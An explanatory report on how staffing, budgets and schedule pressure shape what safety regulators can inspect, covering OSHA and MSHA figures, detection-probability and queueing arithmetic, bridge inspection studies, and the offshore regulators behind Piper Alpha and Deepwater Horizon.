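# Inspection capacity, budgets and schedule pressure in regulators of high-hazard technologies

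## What do safety inspectors do, and what counts as inspection capacity?

A safety regulator is a public body that oversees work that can kill people or cause widespread damage when it goes wrong, such as drilling for oil at sea, running a nuclear reactor, flying passengers or mining coal. The companies that do this work, usually called operators, are responsible for doing it safely day to day. The regulator sets the conditions under which they may operate and checks whether they comply. It can check only a small part of the work, and what it finds depends heavily on how many competent people it has, how long they get for each job and who is waiting for the result. The same limits now apply to the much newer bodies that test advanced AI models.

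Most regulators write rules, grant approvals, inspect, enforce and investigate accidents, but the mix varies. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency for workplace safety, does a lot of inspection but little approval. A company doesn't need an OSHA licence to open a warehouse, for example. Aviation and nuclear regulators spend far more of their effort on approvals, because an airliner or a reactor may not operate without one. Inspectors also benefit from rule-writing. Where no specific rule exists, an OSHA inspector has to rely on the "general duty clause", a catch-all obligation to keep a workplace free of recognised serious hazards, and violations of it are harder to prove. Barab (2026), a former deputy head of OSHA and a sharp critic of the present administration, gives the example of violence against health workers. A rule on it has been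 on OSHA's agenda for more than nine years, and meanwhile the agency has used guidance and some general-duty citations.

An inspection here means an examination of a particular site, machine or set of records at a particular time, by someone with the authority to carry it out. An approval is a decision, made before work starts or changes, that an operator may go ahead. An audit examines the operator's own system for finding and fixing faults, usually by sampling its records to see whether the system works as described. An auditor can miss a cracked weld that an inspector would have caught, and the inspector who finds it may still not learn why the company's own checks missed it.

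Staff shortages are easy to see in approvals but hard to see in inspections. When a regulator has too few people to process approvals, a queue forms and the companies in it complain to politicians, whereas operators don't complain when an inspection doesn't happen.

### One inspection, from plan to follow-up

Before OSHA can choose to inspect a workplace, such as a metal foundry where workers breathe silica dust, someone at the agency has to know that it exists and have a reason to pick it. Unprogrammed inspections respond to deaths, serious incidents and complaints. Programmed inspections go to workplaces that the agency has selected in advance, largely from the injury figures that employers submit. According to Barab, unprogrammed inspections come first, and programmed ones get whatever capacity is left. A shortage therefore first reduces the number of programmed inspections, which might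 have taken place before anyone was injured.

It also makes planning worse. The Labor Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to file their required yearly injury reports between 2016 and 2020. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that OSHA could not tell which establishments had to file, so it could neither remind nor effectively cite those that failed to. According to Barab, the agency checks compliance with the reporting rule only when an inspector is on site. Few visits therefore leave OSHA with poor data, which leads it to make those visits in the wrong places.

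An inspector visiting a foundry usually arrives unannounced, explains the purpose of the visit, walks the floor, talks to workers and reads the injury log. Measuring silica dust can take most of a shift and require sampling pumps, a laboratory and someone trained in industrial hygiene. An office without a hygienist can send a general safety inspector instead. Either visit counts as one inspection in the yearly total, but a general inspector who notices an unguarded machine may still miss the silica.

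To support a finding, the inspector next has to document the hazard, who was exposed to it, which rule it broke and what the employer knew. OSHA can call a violation "willful", its most severe civil category, only if the employer knowingly broke the law or showed plain indifference to it. Proving what the employer knew takes interviews and old emails, and the law gives OSHA only six months from a violation to issue a citation. An inspector with many open cases therefore has a reason to settle for the charge that is quickest to support.

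The citation orders the foundry to correct the fault by a date and usually carries a penalty. If the company contests it, the agency needs lawyers and needs the inspector to testify, which leaves the inspector less time for the next site. Finally, someone should check that the new ventilation works. A return visit is the surest way. A virtual inspection, which relies on photographs, invoices or a video call, costs less but provides less evidence. Follow-up is probably the easiest step for a stretched office to drop, because the file already contains a finding, an order and a promise to fix the fault.

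### From money to useful hours

Inspection capacity is the number of hours of competent inspection a regulator can deliver, given its staff, skills, travel money, tools and access to sites and data. People often use budget or headcount to measure it, but both can be very inaccurate.

Suppose an agency has money for 100 inspectors at 1,800 paid hours a year, or 180,000 hours in total. Twenty posts are vacant, and 15 of the 80 inspectors in post are trainees who cannot yet inspect alone. The other 65 spend half their time on travel, case files, hearings and their own training. That leaves 58,500 hours for inspection, a little under a third of the funded total. If only five of the 65 know how to assess a pressure vessel, the agency has just 4,500 hours a year for pressure vessels. Hiring does not add capacity immediately, because experienced inspectors have to leave their own sites to train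 the recruits. A cut in the travel budget can keep inspectors away from remote sites even when every post is filled.

OSHA's figures show its budget rising 14% while the number of inspectors fell 16%. An archived edition of OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives a budget of about $553 million for fiscal year 2015 and roughly 2,200 inspectors, including those of its state partners (about half the states run their own programmes under federal oversight). The current edition gives a budget of $632 million for 2023 and about 1,850 inspectors. Inflation accounts for much of the gap, and the states pay for part of their own programmes, but someone who looked only at the federal budget would have concluded that inspection capacity was growing.

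A budget cut need not reduce inspections by the same proportion, either. The Trump administration's proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut OSHA's enforcement budget by 13.5%, from $243 million to $210.3 million, and plans for 22,040 inspections, 27% fewer than in 2025. Johnson (2026) reports these figures in *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts*, relying on Barab's analysis of the budget. Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets* quotes the proposal as also encouraging inspectors to assist employers during inspections. Such advice may well prevent injuries, but it would take time away from looking for faults, and neither the number of inspectors nor the number of inspections would show the change.

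### OSHA's inspectors and the 231-year interval

The number of federal OSHA inspectors fell 13%, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to inspector general figures in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, put the federal total for fiscal year 2025 at 618, as reported in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The federation and the inspector general may define an inspector differently. Still, the agency's own data show a loss of more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025, and in February 2026 its new head, David Keeling, wanted to start filling 180 vacancies. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) attributes the decline partly to attrition and partly to a hiring freeze that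 it dates to January 2023, before the present administration took office.

The inspector general's November 2026 report still lists limited inspection resources among OSHA's main problems, along with unreliable data. Two months earlier, the same office had warned OSHA that it might have carried out nearly 500 inspections over 14 months of small employers in low-risk industries, which a rider to its annual appropriation may prohibit. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files. Four inspections met none of the permitted exceptions, and officials attributed the other 23 to coding errors, according to Occupational Health & Safety. The coding errors are more worrying than the possibly prohibited inspections, which are a small share of the total, because OSHA plans its work from the same records.

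How often, then, does an inspector call? OSHA counts more than 8 million worksites and carried out 34,696 federal inspections in fiscal year 2024. Dividing one by the other gives an average interval of about 231 years. The result depends a good deal on which visits go into the sum:

| Visits counted | Visits a year | Average interval for 8 million worksites |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, 2024 | 34,696 | 231 years |
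| Federal, programmed only, 2024 | 17,170 | 466 years |
| Federal, as proposed for 2027 | 22,040 | 363 years |
| Federal and state together, 2015 | 79,291 | 101 years |

Only the last row compares inspections with the worksites they cover. The 8 million worksites include those that state inspectors cover, so dividing them by federal visits alone makes the interval too long. The AFL-CIO's own estimate for federal OSHA is one visit every 191 years, up from 84 years in 1991. The inspector general uses a figure of 11.6 million worksites, which would lengthen the 101-year interval to 146 years.

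Even a correct average would describe almost no actual workplace, because OSHA does not inspect workplaces in turn. About half of its 2024 inspections were programmed (Bloomberg Law, *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*, 2025), and these lean toward high-hazard industries such as construction and manufacturing. Most of the rest followed a complaint or an injury. A roofing contractor with a bad record may see an inspector several times in a decade, while an accountancy office with no complaints or injuries never will. The average also counts a two-hour look at a scaffold the same as weeks in a chemical plant, and it hides differences between states. West Virginia had six OSHA inspectors for 60,000 workplaces in May 2026 (Insurance Journal, *OSHA Has 6 Inspectors for 60,000 West Virginia Workplaces*, 2026). That is 10,000 workplaces per inspector, compared with about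 4,300 nationally when state inspectors are included.

Trends are more informative than the interval. In 2024 OSHA carried out about 41 inspections for each of its 846 inspectors. At that rate, 736 inspectors would carry out about 30,200 a year, and Johnson's percentages imply that OSHA did almost exactly that many in fiscal year 2025. The match is so close partly by luck, since both headcounts are snapshots and the staff kept shrinking, but it is consistent with OSHA's output following its staffing.

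Figures for part of the year vary more. *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (Sullivan and O'Brien, 2026) reported a 20% fall, based on internal Labor Department data. FastDOL (2026), a commercial publisher of enforcement data, calculated a 13.5% fall for April to September and found that state inspections rose 5.3% over the same months. If the state figures are accurate, an economic slowdown is a poor explanation for the federal drop. FastDOL also found that the proactive share of federal inspections fell from 45.1% before October 2025 to 39.6% afterwards, as we would expect from Barab's order of priority. This comparison needs some caution because the federal government shut down for six weeks from 1 October 2025, and a shutdown by itself shifts an agency's work toward emergencies.

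OSHA is an extreme case because it covers millions of sites. Regulators of reactors or offshore rigs have dozens or thousands, and some of these regulators must carry out a fixed minimum number of inspections. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), OSHA's sister agency, must by law inspect every active mine at least twice a year. Nuclear regulators go further and station resident inspectors permanently at power plants. With so few sites, having too few inspectors who understand what they are looking at tends to be a bigger problem than making too few visits.

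### Where cost and schedule pressure act

Cost pressure is pressure to spend less on a check, or to avoid a finding because acting on it is expensive. Schedule pressure is pressure to finish a check or grant an approval by a certain date, regardless of what work remains. Either can affect the operator, the regulator as an institution or the individual inspector, and the effects differ enough that they should be considered separately.

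Schedule pressure on an operator affects how many faults there are for inspectors to find. A manager who is behind on a delivery postpones maintenance or runs a machine with its guard off. More inspectors may catch more of these faults, but they do not relieve the pressure that causes them.

Pressure acts on the institution through budgets, hiring freezes, legal limits on whom the agency may visit, and targets. Targets can distort both the agency's work and its records of that work. MSHA reported completing nearly 100% of its mandatory inspections in fiscal years 2018 to 2021, but the inspector general later estimated that it had missed 1,589 of them. Barab attributes part of the shortfall to Covid and part to mines wrongly listed as new or abandoned, so we shouldn't assume that the whole gap came from the agency protecting its completion rate. Still, anyone who judged MSHA's capacity by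 its reported completion rate in those years would have seen no shortage.

Inspectors feel pressure from caseloads, deadlines and supervisors' expectations. They respond in small decisions that are hard for outsiders to see, such as how long to stay, what to write down and how serious to rate a violation. ISHN's *Workplace safety news* reports that six Democratic senators wrote to the Labor Department that OSHA's inspections had yielded 42% fewer willful violations, and opened an inquiry into whether the administration may be discouraging inspectors from enforcing the law. If that fall covers the same six months as the 20% drop in inspections, willful violations per inspection fell by more than a quarter, which the drop in inspections cannot explain.

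A shortage of hours per case could still explain why there were fewer willful citations, because willful violations take the longest to prove. The loss of the most experienced staff could also explain it, as could a batch of cases that were still open when the citations were counted. The senators suspect something closer to regulatory capture, in which a regulator skews its decisions toward the interests of the industry it regulates. Citation totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Case files might be, if they record how many hours each inspector had and whether a supervisor downgraded the charge.

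## How does the chance of finding a fault depend on hours, samples and visits?

Detection probability is the chance that an inspection programme finds an existing fault before it causes harm. An inspector has to look at the faulty item in time and recognise that something is wrong with it. More hours help with all of this, though rarely in proportion, and fairly simple arithmetic shows where losing an hour lowers the detection probability most.

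### Checking a sample

Suppose a plant has 200 pressure-relief valves. Four are faulty and nobody knows which. An inspector has 40 hours, each valve takes an hour to test, and she picks 40 at random without testing any valve twice (statisticians call this sampling without replacement). Write N for the number of items, d for the number of faulty ones and n for the number inspected. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n items from N, and C(N−d, n) of those choices contain only sound items. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every fault, so:

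P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N−d, n)/C(N, n)

Suppose 4 of 200 valves are faulty and an inspector tests 40. The probability of missing the first faulty valve is 160/200. If it is missed, the probability of missing the second is 159/199, followed by 158/198 and 157/197 for the third and fourth. The product is about 0.41, so the chance of finding at least one faulty valve is 59%. With only 25 hours, the chance is about 42%.

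Cutting the hours by 37.5% therefore reduces the chance of finding at least one of the four faulty valves by about 30%. The loss is greater if only one valve is faulty, because the chance of finding it is n/N, which falls from 20% to 12.5%, in proportion to the hours. A sample of 40 contains all four faulty valves only about once in 700 tries, so an inspector who finds one has good reason to test more.

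Nuclear safeguards inspectors, who check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, do this calculation in reverse. They choose an acceptable chance β of missing everything and work out how many items to inspect:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The rule comes from treating each faulty item as if it escaped independently with probability 1 − n/N. All d then escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d, and setting this equal to β gives the formula. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that this approximation exceeds the exact answer by at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards. For the 200 valves, accepting a 5% chance of missing all four faults means testing 106 (the exact figure is 105). Rarer faults take more tests to find, and a well-run plant has mostly rare faults. If 20 valves were faulty, 28 tests would be enough, but if only one were,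 it would take 190.

The rule needs a value for d, and safeguards inspectors can get one from physics. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a store has 200 containers of 2 kg each, a thief could take 8 kg by emptying four containers or by removing a tenth from each of 40. A quick, crude measurement will detect an empty container, but the inspector has to check 106 containers. Detecting a missing tenth takes a slow, precise instrument, but she needs to use it on only 15. Safeguards inspectors therefore combine many quick measurements with a few careful ones. Safety inspectors can use the same method, but they usually have no natural value for d, because a single bad valve may be enough to cause an explosion.

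All of this assumes a random sample. Suppose the 200 valves are spread evenly across five buildings, the four faulty ones came from the same bad batch and are all in one building, and the inspector saves walking time by testing every valve in a single building. Her chance of finding a fault drops from 59% to 20%, for the same 40 hours. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures (plant-health rules), includes a separate formula for pests that cluster.

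So far the inspector has recognised every faulty valve she tested. If she recognises only half of them and tests 40 valves, each faulty valve has about a 1 in 10 chance of being found (1 in 5 that she tests it, times 1 in 2 that she notices the fault). Her chance of finding at least one faulty valve falls from 59% to about 34% if she tests 40 valves, and from 42% to about 23% if she tests 25. An inspector who notices every fault in the valves she tests is therefore more likely to find one in 25 hours than an inspector who misses half of them is in 40 hours.

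### How long to spend on each item

Whether an inspector recognises a fault depends partly on how long she looks. The simplest model supposes that in every minute of looking she has the same small chance of noticing a fault she has not yet noticed. After t hours the chance that she has found it is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ measures how quickly this inspector finds faults of this kind. If the inspector recognises half of them in an hour, λ is about 0.69 per hour. The inspector would then recognise 29% in half an hour, 75% in two hours and 88% in three. Each extra hour adds less than the one before.

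If the inspector could move between valves in no time, the curve implies that a quick look at every valve would be best. With 40 hours to spend, an hour on each of 40 valves gives the 34% above, half an hour on each of 80 gives 39%, and 12 minutes on each of all 200 gives 43%. But if she needs 15 minutes to reach each valve and open its housing, 12 minutes per valve leaves no time for inspection. The best plan is then about an hour per valve, including about 46 minutes of looking. A regulator that cuts its hours, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did for reactors in 2026, has to choose between inspecting fewer things and inspecting them faster. The better choice depends on set-up time and on whether the faults that matter are visible at a glance.

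The curve also overstates the chance of finding a fault, because it eventually reaches 100%. Some faults, such as a crack inside a weld, are invisible however long the inspector looks, and finding them requires a different instrument.

### Forty-nine inspectors on the same bridges

Regulators seldom know what share of faults their inspectors recognise, because nobody has a full list of the faults to compare with the findings. One way to find out is to send many inspectors to the same structure. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reports a study in which 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. Everyone got the same instructions and tools. Observers recorded what each inspector looked at, for how long and from what distance.

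Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which the inspector rates the deck, the superstructure and the substructure on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). On average, each part of each bridge received four or five different ratings. The ratings of one deck ran from 2 (critical) to 7 (good), and the researchers had rated it 4. They estimated that 95% of ratings fall within two points of the average, a range that covers half of the ten-point scale. The amount of federal bridge money each state receives depends partly on such ratings.

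Two more tasks were in-depth inspections, the close-up kind that agencies order to find cracks. On one bridge, 44 inspectors had two hours and a boom lift to examine part of the steelwork, which had seven crack-like marks in its welds. Between them, the inspectors should have checked those marks 304 times, but they reported a crack in only 12 of those checks, or 3.9%. They also reported 43 cracks at welds that had no such mark.

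The 3.9% figure is widely cited, but the seven marks were probably not real cracks, because none gave a positive result when the researchers later tested them with dye and magnetic particles. An inspector who saw a mark, judged it to be a line in the paint and moved on would count as having missed it, although he was probably right. The results for other faults on the two bridges don't have this problem. Three bolted connections had visibly loose nuts, and inspectors reported them in 24% of checks. On the second bridge, all 42 inspectors noticed that the paint was failing, but only two noticed a missing rivet head, which the researchers had removed.

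Campbell, Snyder and colleagues at Purdue University later tested inspectors on cracks whose position and length the researchers knew. For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), they hung girder sections about 25 feet up on an outdoor frame, some with fatigue cracks grown in a laboratory and some with fine cuts that imitated cracks. Inspectors on the ground found 4% of the cracks, although flanges hid some of them completely. Working from a lift, they found 11% of the cracks in bare weathering steel, where rust had gradually covered them. Six of the 11 inspectors who tried this part found none. Cracks in painted steel were easier to find, and the best of 30 inspectors found 60 of 70. So people can find most cracks by eye under good conditions, but the result depends heavily on the person, the surface and how close they can get.

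How much of the difference is down to time? In the highway study, observers scored each inspector from 0 to 10 for how much of the welding he had actually examined:

| Thoroughness score | Share of inspectors | Average time taken | Crack-like marks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 45% | 80 minutes | 8.0% |
| 5 to 7 | 18% | 64 minutes | 1.9% |
| 0 to 4 | 36% | 48 minutes | none |

The same pattern appeared with the loose bolts, where almost nine in ten of the correct findings came from inspectors who spent at least 72 minutes. The inspectors chose their own times, so this doesn't measure how detection improves with search time. Careful people may be slower, and an inspector who finds a fault has to stop and write it down, then perhaps looks harder for others. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking*, which analyses 30 hands-on inspections of specimens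 with known cracks, also found that detection was correlated with duration, as well as with experience, training and temperature. The same explanations could apply there.

The highway study also gives some reason to doubt that extra time alone would have helped. Inspectors had two hours and used 64 minutes on average. Those who reported no defects took 43 minutes, 25 fewer than they had predicted. They were not short of time that day, but in their normal jobs they inspected about 500 bridges a year, compared with 254 for those who reported a crack. They may have learned to work fast because of a heavy workload, though this is a guess. Only seven people reported any of the crack-like marks, and the researchers compared them with the others on about 20 factors, so a few of the correlations are probably due to chance.

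If the inspector in the valve example detected faults at the 24% rate found for loose bolts, her chance of finding one in a sample of 40 would fall to 18%. Even if she tested all 200 valves, she would have only a 67% chance of finding at least one of the four faulty ones. The bridge evidence is still current, at least as to method, because visual inspection remains the standard way to find cracks in steel bridges, according to *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, a research note from California's transport department (Caltrans).

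### Coming back for another look

Most faults grow over time. A crack, for example, is invisible at first, then visible for a while, and then the part breaks. If a fault is visible for T months before it causes a failure, and inspectors come every I months on dates unrelated to the fault, the chance that at least one visit falls while the fault is visible is T/I, or 100% if T is longer than I. For a fault that is visible for six months, a yearly visit gives a 50% chance and a visit every two years gives 25%. US law requires at least two inspections a year at surface mines. If these were evenly spaced, one would always fall within the six months, but for a fault visible for only six weeks the chance would be 25%.

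The inspector still has to recognise the fault when she arrives. If she recognises half the faults she sees, a yearly visit with a 50% chance of happening while the fault is visible has a 25% chance of finding it. If the fault stays visible for k visits and she has a chance r of recognising it on each, the probability that she recognises it at least once is 1 − (1 − r)^k. At r = 50%, four visits give a 94% chance.

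That figure is usually too high, because it is calculated as if each visit were an independent attempt. Suppose inspectors recognise half of all faults 90% of the time, because their training covers them, and the other half only 10% of the time. The average chance of finding a fault on the first visit is still 50%. After four visits the chance of having found a given fault is 67%, because inspectors have found nearly all the easy faults but missed most of the hard ones. If they could never see the hard ones, the chance would never exceed 50%, however many visits they made.

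The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the nuclear industry, reviewed the reactor near-misses of 2012 and noted that many involved design and operating problems that the plants' own tests and inspections had repeatedly missed for years, sometimes decades. The group wanted the NRC to ask after each near-miss whether its baseline inspections, the minimum that every plant receives, could have found the problem sooner. A list of near-misses over-represents the faults that inspectors missed, so it cannot give a detection rate. But inspections would be very unlikely to keep missing a fault for decades if each were an independent attempt with a decent chance of finding it.

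Individual inspectors also tend to miss particular kinds of fault. According to a summary of the Federal Highway Administration's bridge study, inspectors who noted small, detailed defects on one bridge tended to note them on others, and those who noticed large distortions were similarly consistent. Their expectations also seem to have mattered. On the bridge with the weld marks, 57% of all inspectors listed fatigue problems beforehand among the faults they thought likely, compared with 86% of those who went on to report a mark. A second visit therefore adds most when a different person makes it or the same person uses a different instrument, although a new inspector won't know the site.

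### When work arrives almost as fast as it leaves

Regulators also have to answer applications, and a shortage of hours delays their decisions. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from application to decision is 1/(c − a) months, where c is the average number of applications the office can process in a month and a is the average number that arrive.

| Applications a month, with capacity for 10 | Average time to a decision | Average number in the office |
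|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 1 |
| 8 | 15 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 |

The office has enough capacity in every row, and the delay comes from an uneven workload. In a quiet week reviewers run out of applications, and they cannot save the spare hours for a busy week. An office with plenty of slack soon clears a backlog, but one working at 95% of capacity has so little slack that the effects of one bad month last a long time.

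A small loss of staff can therefore cause a large backlog. With eight applications a month and capacity for ten, the average wait is half a month. If the office loses 15% of its capacity, the wait rises to two months. If it loses 20%, arrivals equal capacity and the average wait keeps growing. This crude model assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely. Several reviewers sharing steadier work would have shorter queues, but their queues would also grow sharply as the office approached full capacity.

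Managers rarely let a queue grow indefinitely, and the quickest remedy is to spend less time on each application. Suppose each review takes an hour and finds half the faults, as with the valves. Cutting it to 45 minutes raises capacity by a third and eliminates the queue, but it also lowers the share of faults found from 50% to 41%. That drop would not appear in figures for completed reviews or waiting times. Deadlines and the ends of shifts can also change what inspectors record, even when nobody has decided to shorten inspections.

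### Operators who respond to the odds

Operators might maintain their valves differently if the chance of detection changes. In the standard economic account of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (1998) survey in *Public Enforcement of Law*, someone considering breaking a rule compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the operator of the 200 valves can save $10,000 by skipping maintenance, which will leave four valves faulty, and would pay a $40,000 fine if the inspector found any of them. Skipping maintenance is profitable if the chance of detection is below 25%. An inspector who recognises half of the faults in the valves she tests has a 34% chance of finding at least one with 40 hours and a 23% chance with 25 hours. Cutting her hours from 40 to 25 therefore makes her miss more of the existing faults, and also makes it profitable for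 the operator to skip the maintenance that would prevent them.

Real operators don't know the detection probability, and a plant manager also has to think about explosions, insurance and lawsuits. Deterrence depends on what operators believe about inspection, so a cut they hear about may change their behaviour before it affects any visits.

Inspection games model the regulator's response as well as the operators'. If every operator complied, visits would waste money and the regulator would stop making them, so operators would start to cheat. If every operator cheated, each visit would be worth many times its cost. Neither state is stable. In the simplest version, both sides end up choosing at random, at rates that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

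Suppose the gain and fine are the same, but an inspector has a 50% chance of recognising a violation when she visits. The operator is indifferent between complying and violating when the regulator visits half of the time, because that gives the 25% chance of detection calculated above. If a visit costs $2,000 and finding a violation is worth $40,000 to the regulator, the regulator is indifferent between visiting and not visiting when 10% of operators are violating. If the fine doubles, the regulator needs to visit only a quarter of the time, but the rate of violation stays at 10%, because it depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits.

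This result assumes that the regulator decides on each visit separately. A regulator that commits to a number of visits in advance, through a statute or a published programme that it sticks to, can keep the visiting rate just above the operator's threshold and deter nearly everyone. It should not publish the dates, because an operator who knows that the inspector comes every June can leave maintenance until May.

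Operators can also reduce an inspector's chance of recognising a fault in front of her. Heyes (1994) argues that a firm partly chooses its own "inspectability", and cites extensive though anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. A firm that scatters its records or makes a valve awkward to reach lowers λ in the search curve. Extra inspection hours may then find fewer faults than the curve predicts, because firms with something to hide have a reason to spend more on hiding it.

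### Estimating what inspectors missed

A regulator's records contain only the violations its inspectors found, so a plant with few recorded violations may be well run or badly inspected. The researchers in the bridge study could settle such questions because they had examined the bridges themselves, but nobody can examine every working reactor this way.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate the two explanations statistically, using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. The idea is to model two things at once. One equation predicts whether a plant is in violation, from the plant's characteristics. Another predicts whether an inspector who faces a violation will detect it. A violation enters the records only if both things happen, so:

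P(violation recorded) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

The data show only how often inspectors record violations, which depends on both how often plants are in violation and how often inspectors detect it. These two rates can be separated because different inspectors visit comparable plants. Suppose inspector A records a violation on 30% of her visits and inspector B on 15% of his. If their plants are equally likely to be in violation, B detects violations half as often as A does, and the true violation rate is at least 30%. It could be much higher, because the records would be the same if plants were in violation on 60% of visits and A detected half of those violations and B a quarter. Comparing inspectors gives their relative detection rates, but estimating the total number of missed violations requires further assumptions about the mathematical form of the equations for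 violation and detection.

Feinstein's models also allowed for violations that persist between inspections, since a fault that one inspector misses in March may be the one that another records in September. He used the models to study which factors are associated with non-compliance, to rank plants by their propensity to violate and to examine how detection rates vary. This ranking can differ from one based on raw counts because it accounts for the possibility that a plant has a clean record only because its inspector was lenient or overstretched. He set out the general approach in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), and economists have since applied it to tax audits, where recorded evasion also depends on who examined the return.

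The method depends on the plants being comparable, and they may not be. If the NRC sends its best inspectors to the worst plants, A's higher count may reflect the condition of her plants rather than her skill at spotting faults. Analysts can adjust for a plant's age or design, but not for a bad reputation known only to the regional office. The problem is worse with resident inspectors, because when an inspector has only worked at one plant, analysts can't separate her effect on the count from the plant's.

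It is also possible that A is stricter, not more observant. Both inspectors may notice the same loose cable, but only A writes it up. In 2013 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described several points at which NRC staff have to use professional judgement, including when they decide whether a concern counts as a finding and how serious a violation is. If we use a model that assumes every recorded violation is real, we will mistake A's strictness for skill and overestimate how much B missed. Sending both inspectors independently to the same few plants, and comparing their notes as well as their formal findings, would help to tell strictness from skill.

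## How did offshore drilling regulators fall behind the industry they inspected?

Investigators of the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea in 1988 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 examined the regulators as well as the companies. Both regulators were short of inspectors. The inspectors who went offshore spent most of their time on equipment and records, but many of the faults that led to the disasters lay in how the companies planned and managed the work.

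### Piper Alpha

Occidental Petroleum ran Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 a maintenance crew removed the safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, and closed the opening with a metal plate. They had not put the valve back when their shift ended. That night the other pump stopped, and the night crew, who didn't know the valve was missing, started the first one. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire later burst the gas pipelines that connected Piper to other platforms, and 167 people died.

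Platforms use a permit-to-work system to prevent this kind of accident. Anyone who takes equipment apart fills in a form, and nobody may start the equipment until the form is signed off. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that Piper's crew had often departed from the procedure and that outgoing shifts did not reliably tell the next shift about unfinished jobs. The crew also switched the fire pumps to manual when divers were in the water, so the pumps did not start automatically on the night of the fire, and nobody could reach them.

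The Department of Energy then had only a handful of inspectors for more than a hundred offshore installations. One of them had spent a day on Piper in June 1988, partly to follow up a worker's death the previous September, which had exposed weaknesses in the same permit and handover procedures. He was satisfied that Occidental had learned from the death. In *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), Cullen called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". Inspectors had missed several faults that he thought they could easily have found.

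Cullen blamed this partly on persistent understaffing and poor guidance, but he also doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. An inspector who walks around a platform for a day can see a corroded pipe, but he will miss a bad handover unless he is there at the shift change or compares the permits with the work. If he does neither, he is hardly more likely to find the problem by staying a second day.

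The Department of Energy was also responsible for promoting oil production. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991. He also recommended that every operator write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its installation is safe enough to run. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, explain how it controls each hazard and describe how it manages safety. The regulator examines the case before the installation may operate, and its inspectors can then check whether the company follows it. This lets the regulator inspect management, but it needs staff who can judge whether an argument is sound, even when it is well written.

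### Fifty-five inspectors, then and later

The United States did not adopt the British system. From 1982 the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. The most widely used comparison comes from *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. MMS had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 in 2006, while the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009.

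The committee's memo also counts about 60 inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, but that was probably the national total. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) lists 61 inspectors across the agency, with 55 in the Gulf, five on the Pacific coast and one in Alaska. Either way, the number of inspectors had hardly changed in 25 years.

The workload is harder to measure, because inspectors visit platforms and rigs, and one platform can serve many wells:

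| Gulf of Mexico | Around 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Production facilities | just under 3,400 | about 3,100 |
| Drilling rigs | about 200 | about 100 |
| Share of rigs in deep water | 19% | 37% |

According to these figures from Interior's inspector general, inspectors had fewer sites to visit in 2009 than a decade earlier. The share of rigs in deep water nearly doubled, but the total number of rigs halved, so the number in deep water stayed at just under 40. The inspectors' work became harder because the rigs were farther out, the equipment was more complex and the platforms were ageing (about half had operated for at least 20 years). The agency probably fell behind by less than the number of wells per inspector suggests, but the number of platforms per inspector hides the shortfall.

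The inspectors were busy. In 2009 the Gulf office's 55 inspectors carried out 561 drilling inspections and about 3,300 production inspections, 41% of them alone. If they did the rest in pairs, each inspector took part in an average of about 110 inspections, in addition to checking pipelines and meters and investigating accidents.

MMS inspectors still fell short of their targets. According to the House memo, the policy in the Gulf was to visit every facility at least once a year, as the law requires, and every rig at least once a month while it was drilling. The inspector general found that MMS did not inspect every facility annually, and that the average interval had reached 13 months in one district and 15 in another before the agency began visiting sites it considered low-risk only every other year. MMS had meant to rely on operators to inspect those sites in the years between, but did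 not require them to submit the results. Nobody could find a written version of the monthly rule for rigs. With about 100 rigs, 561 drilling inspections average five to six per rig in a year, so either the average rig was drilling for only half the year or MMS often missed its monthly target.

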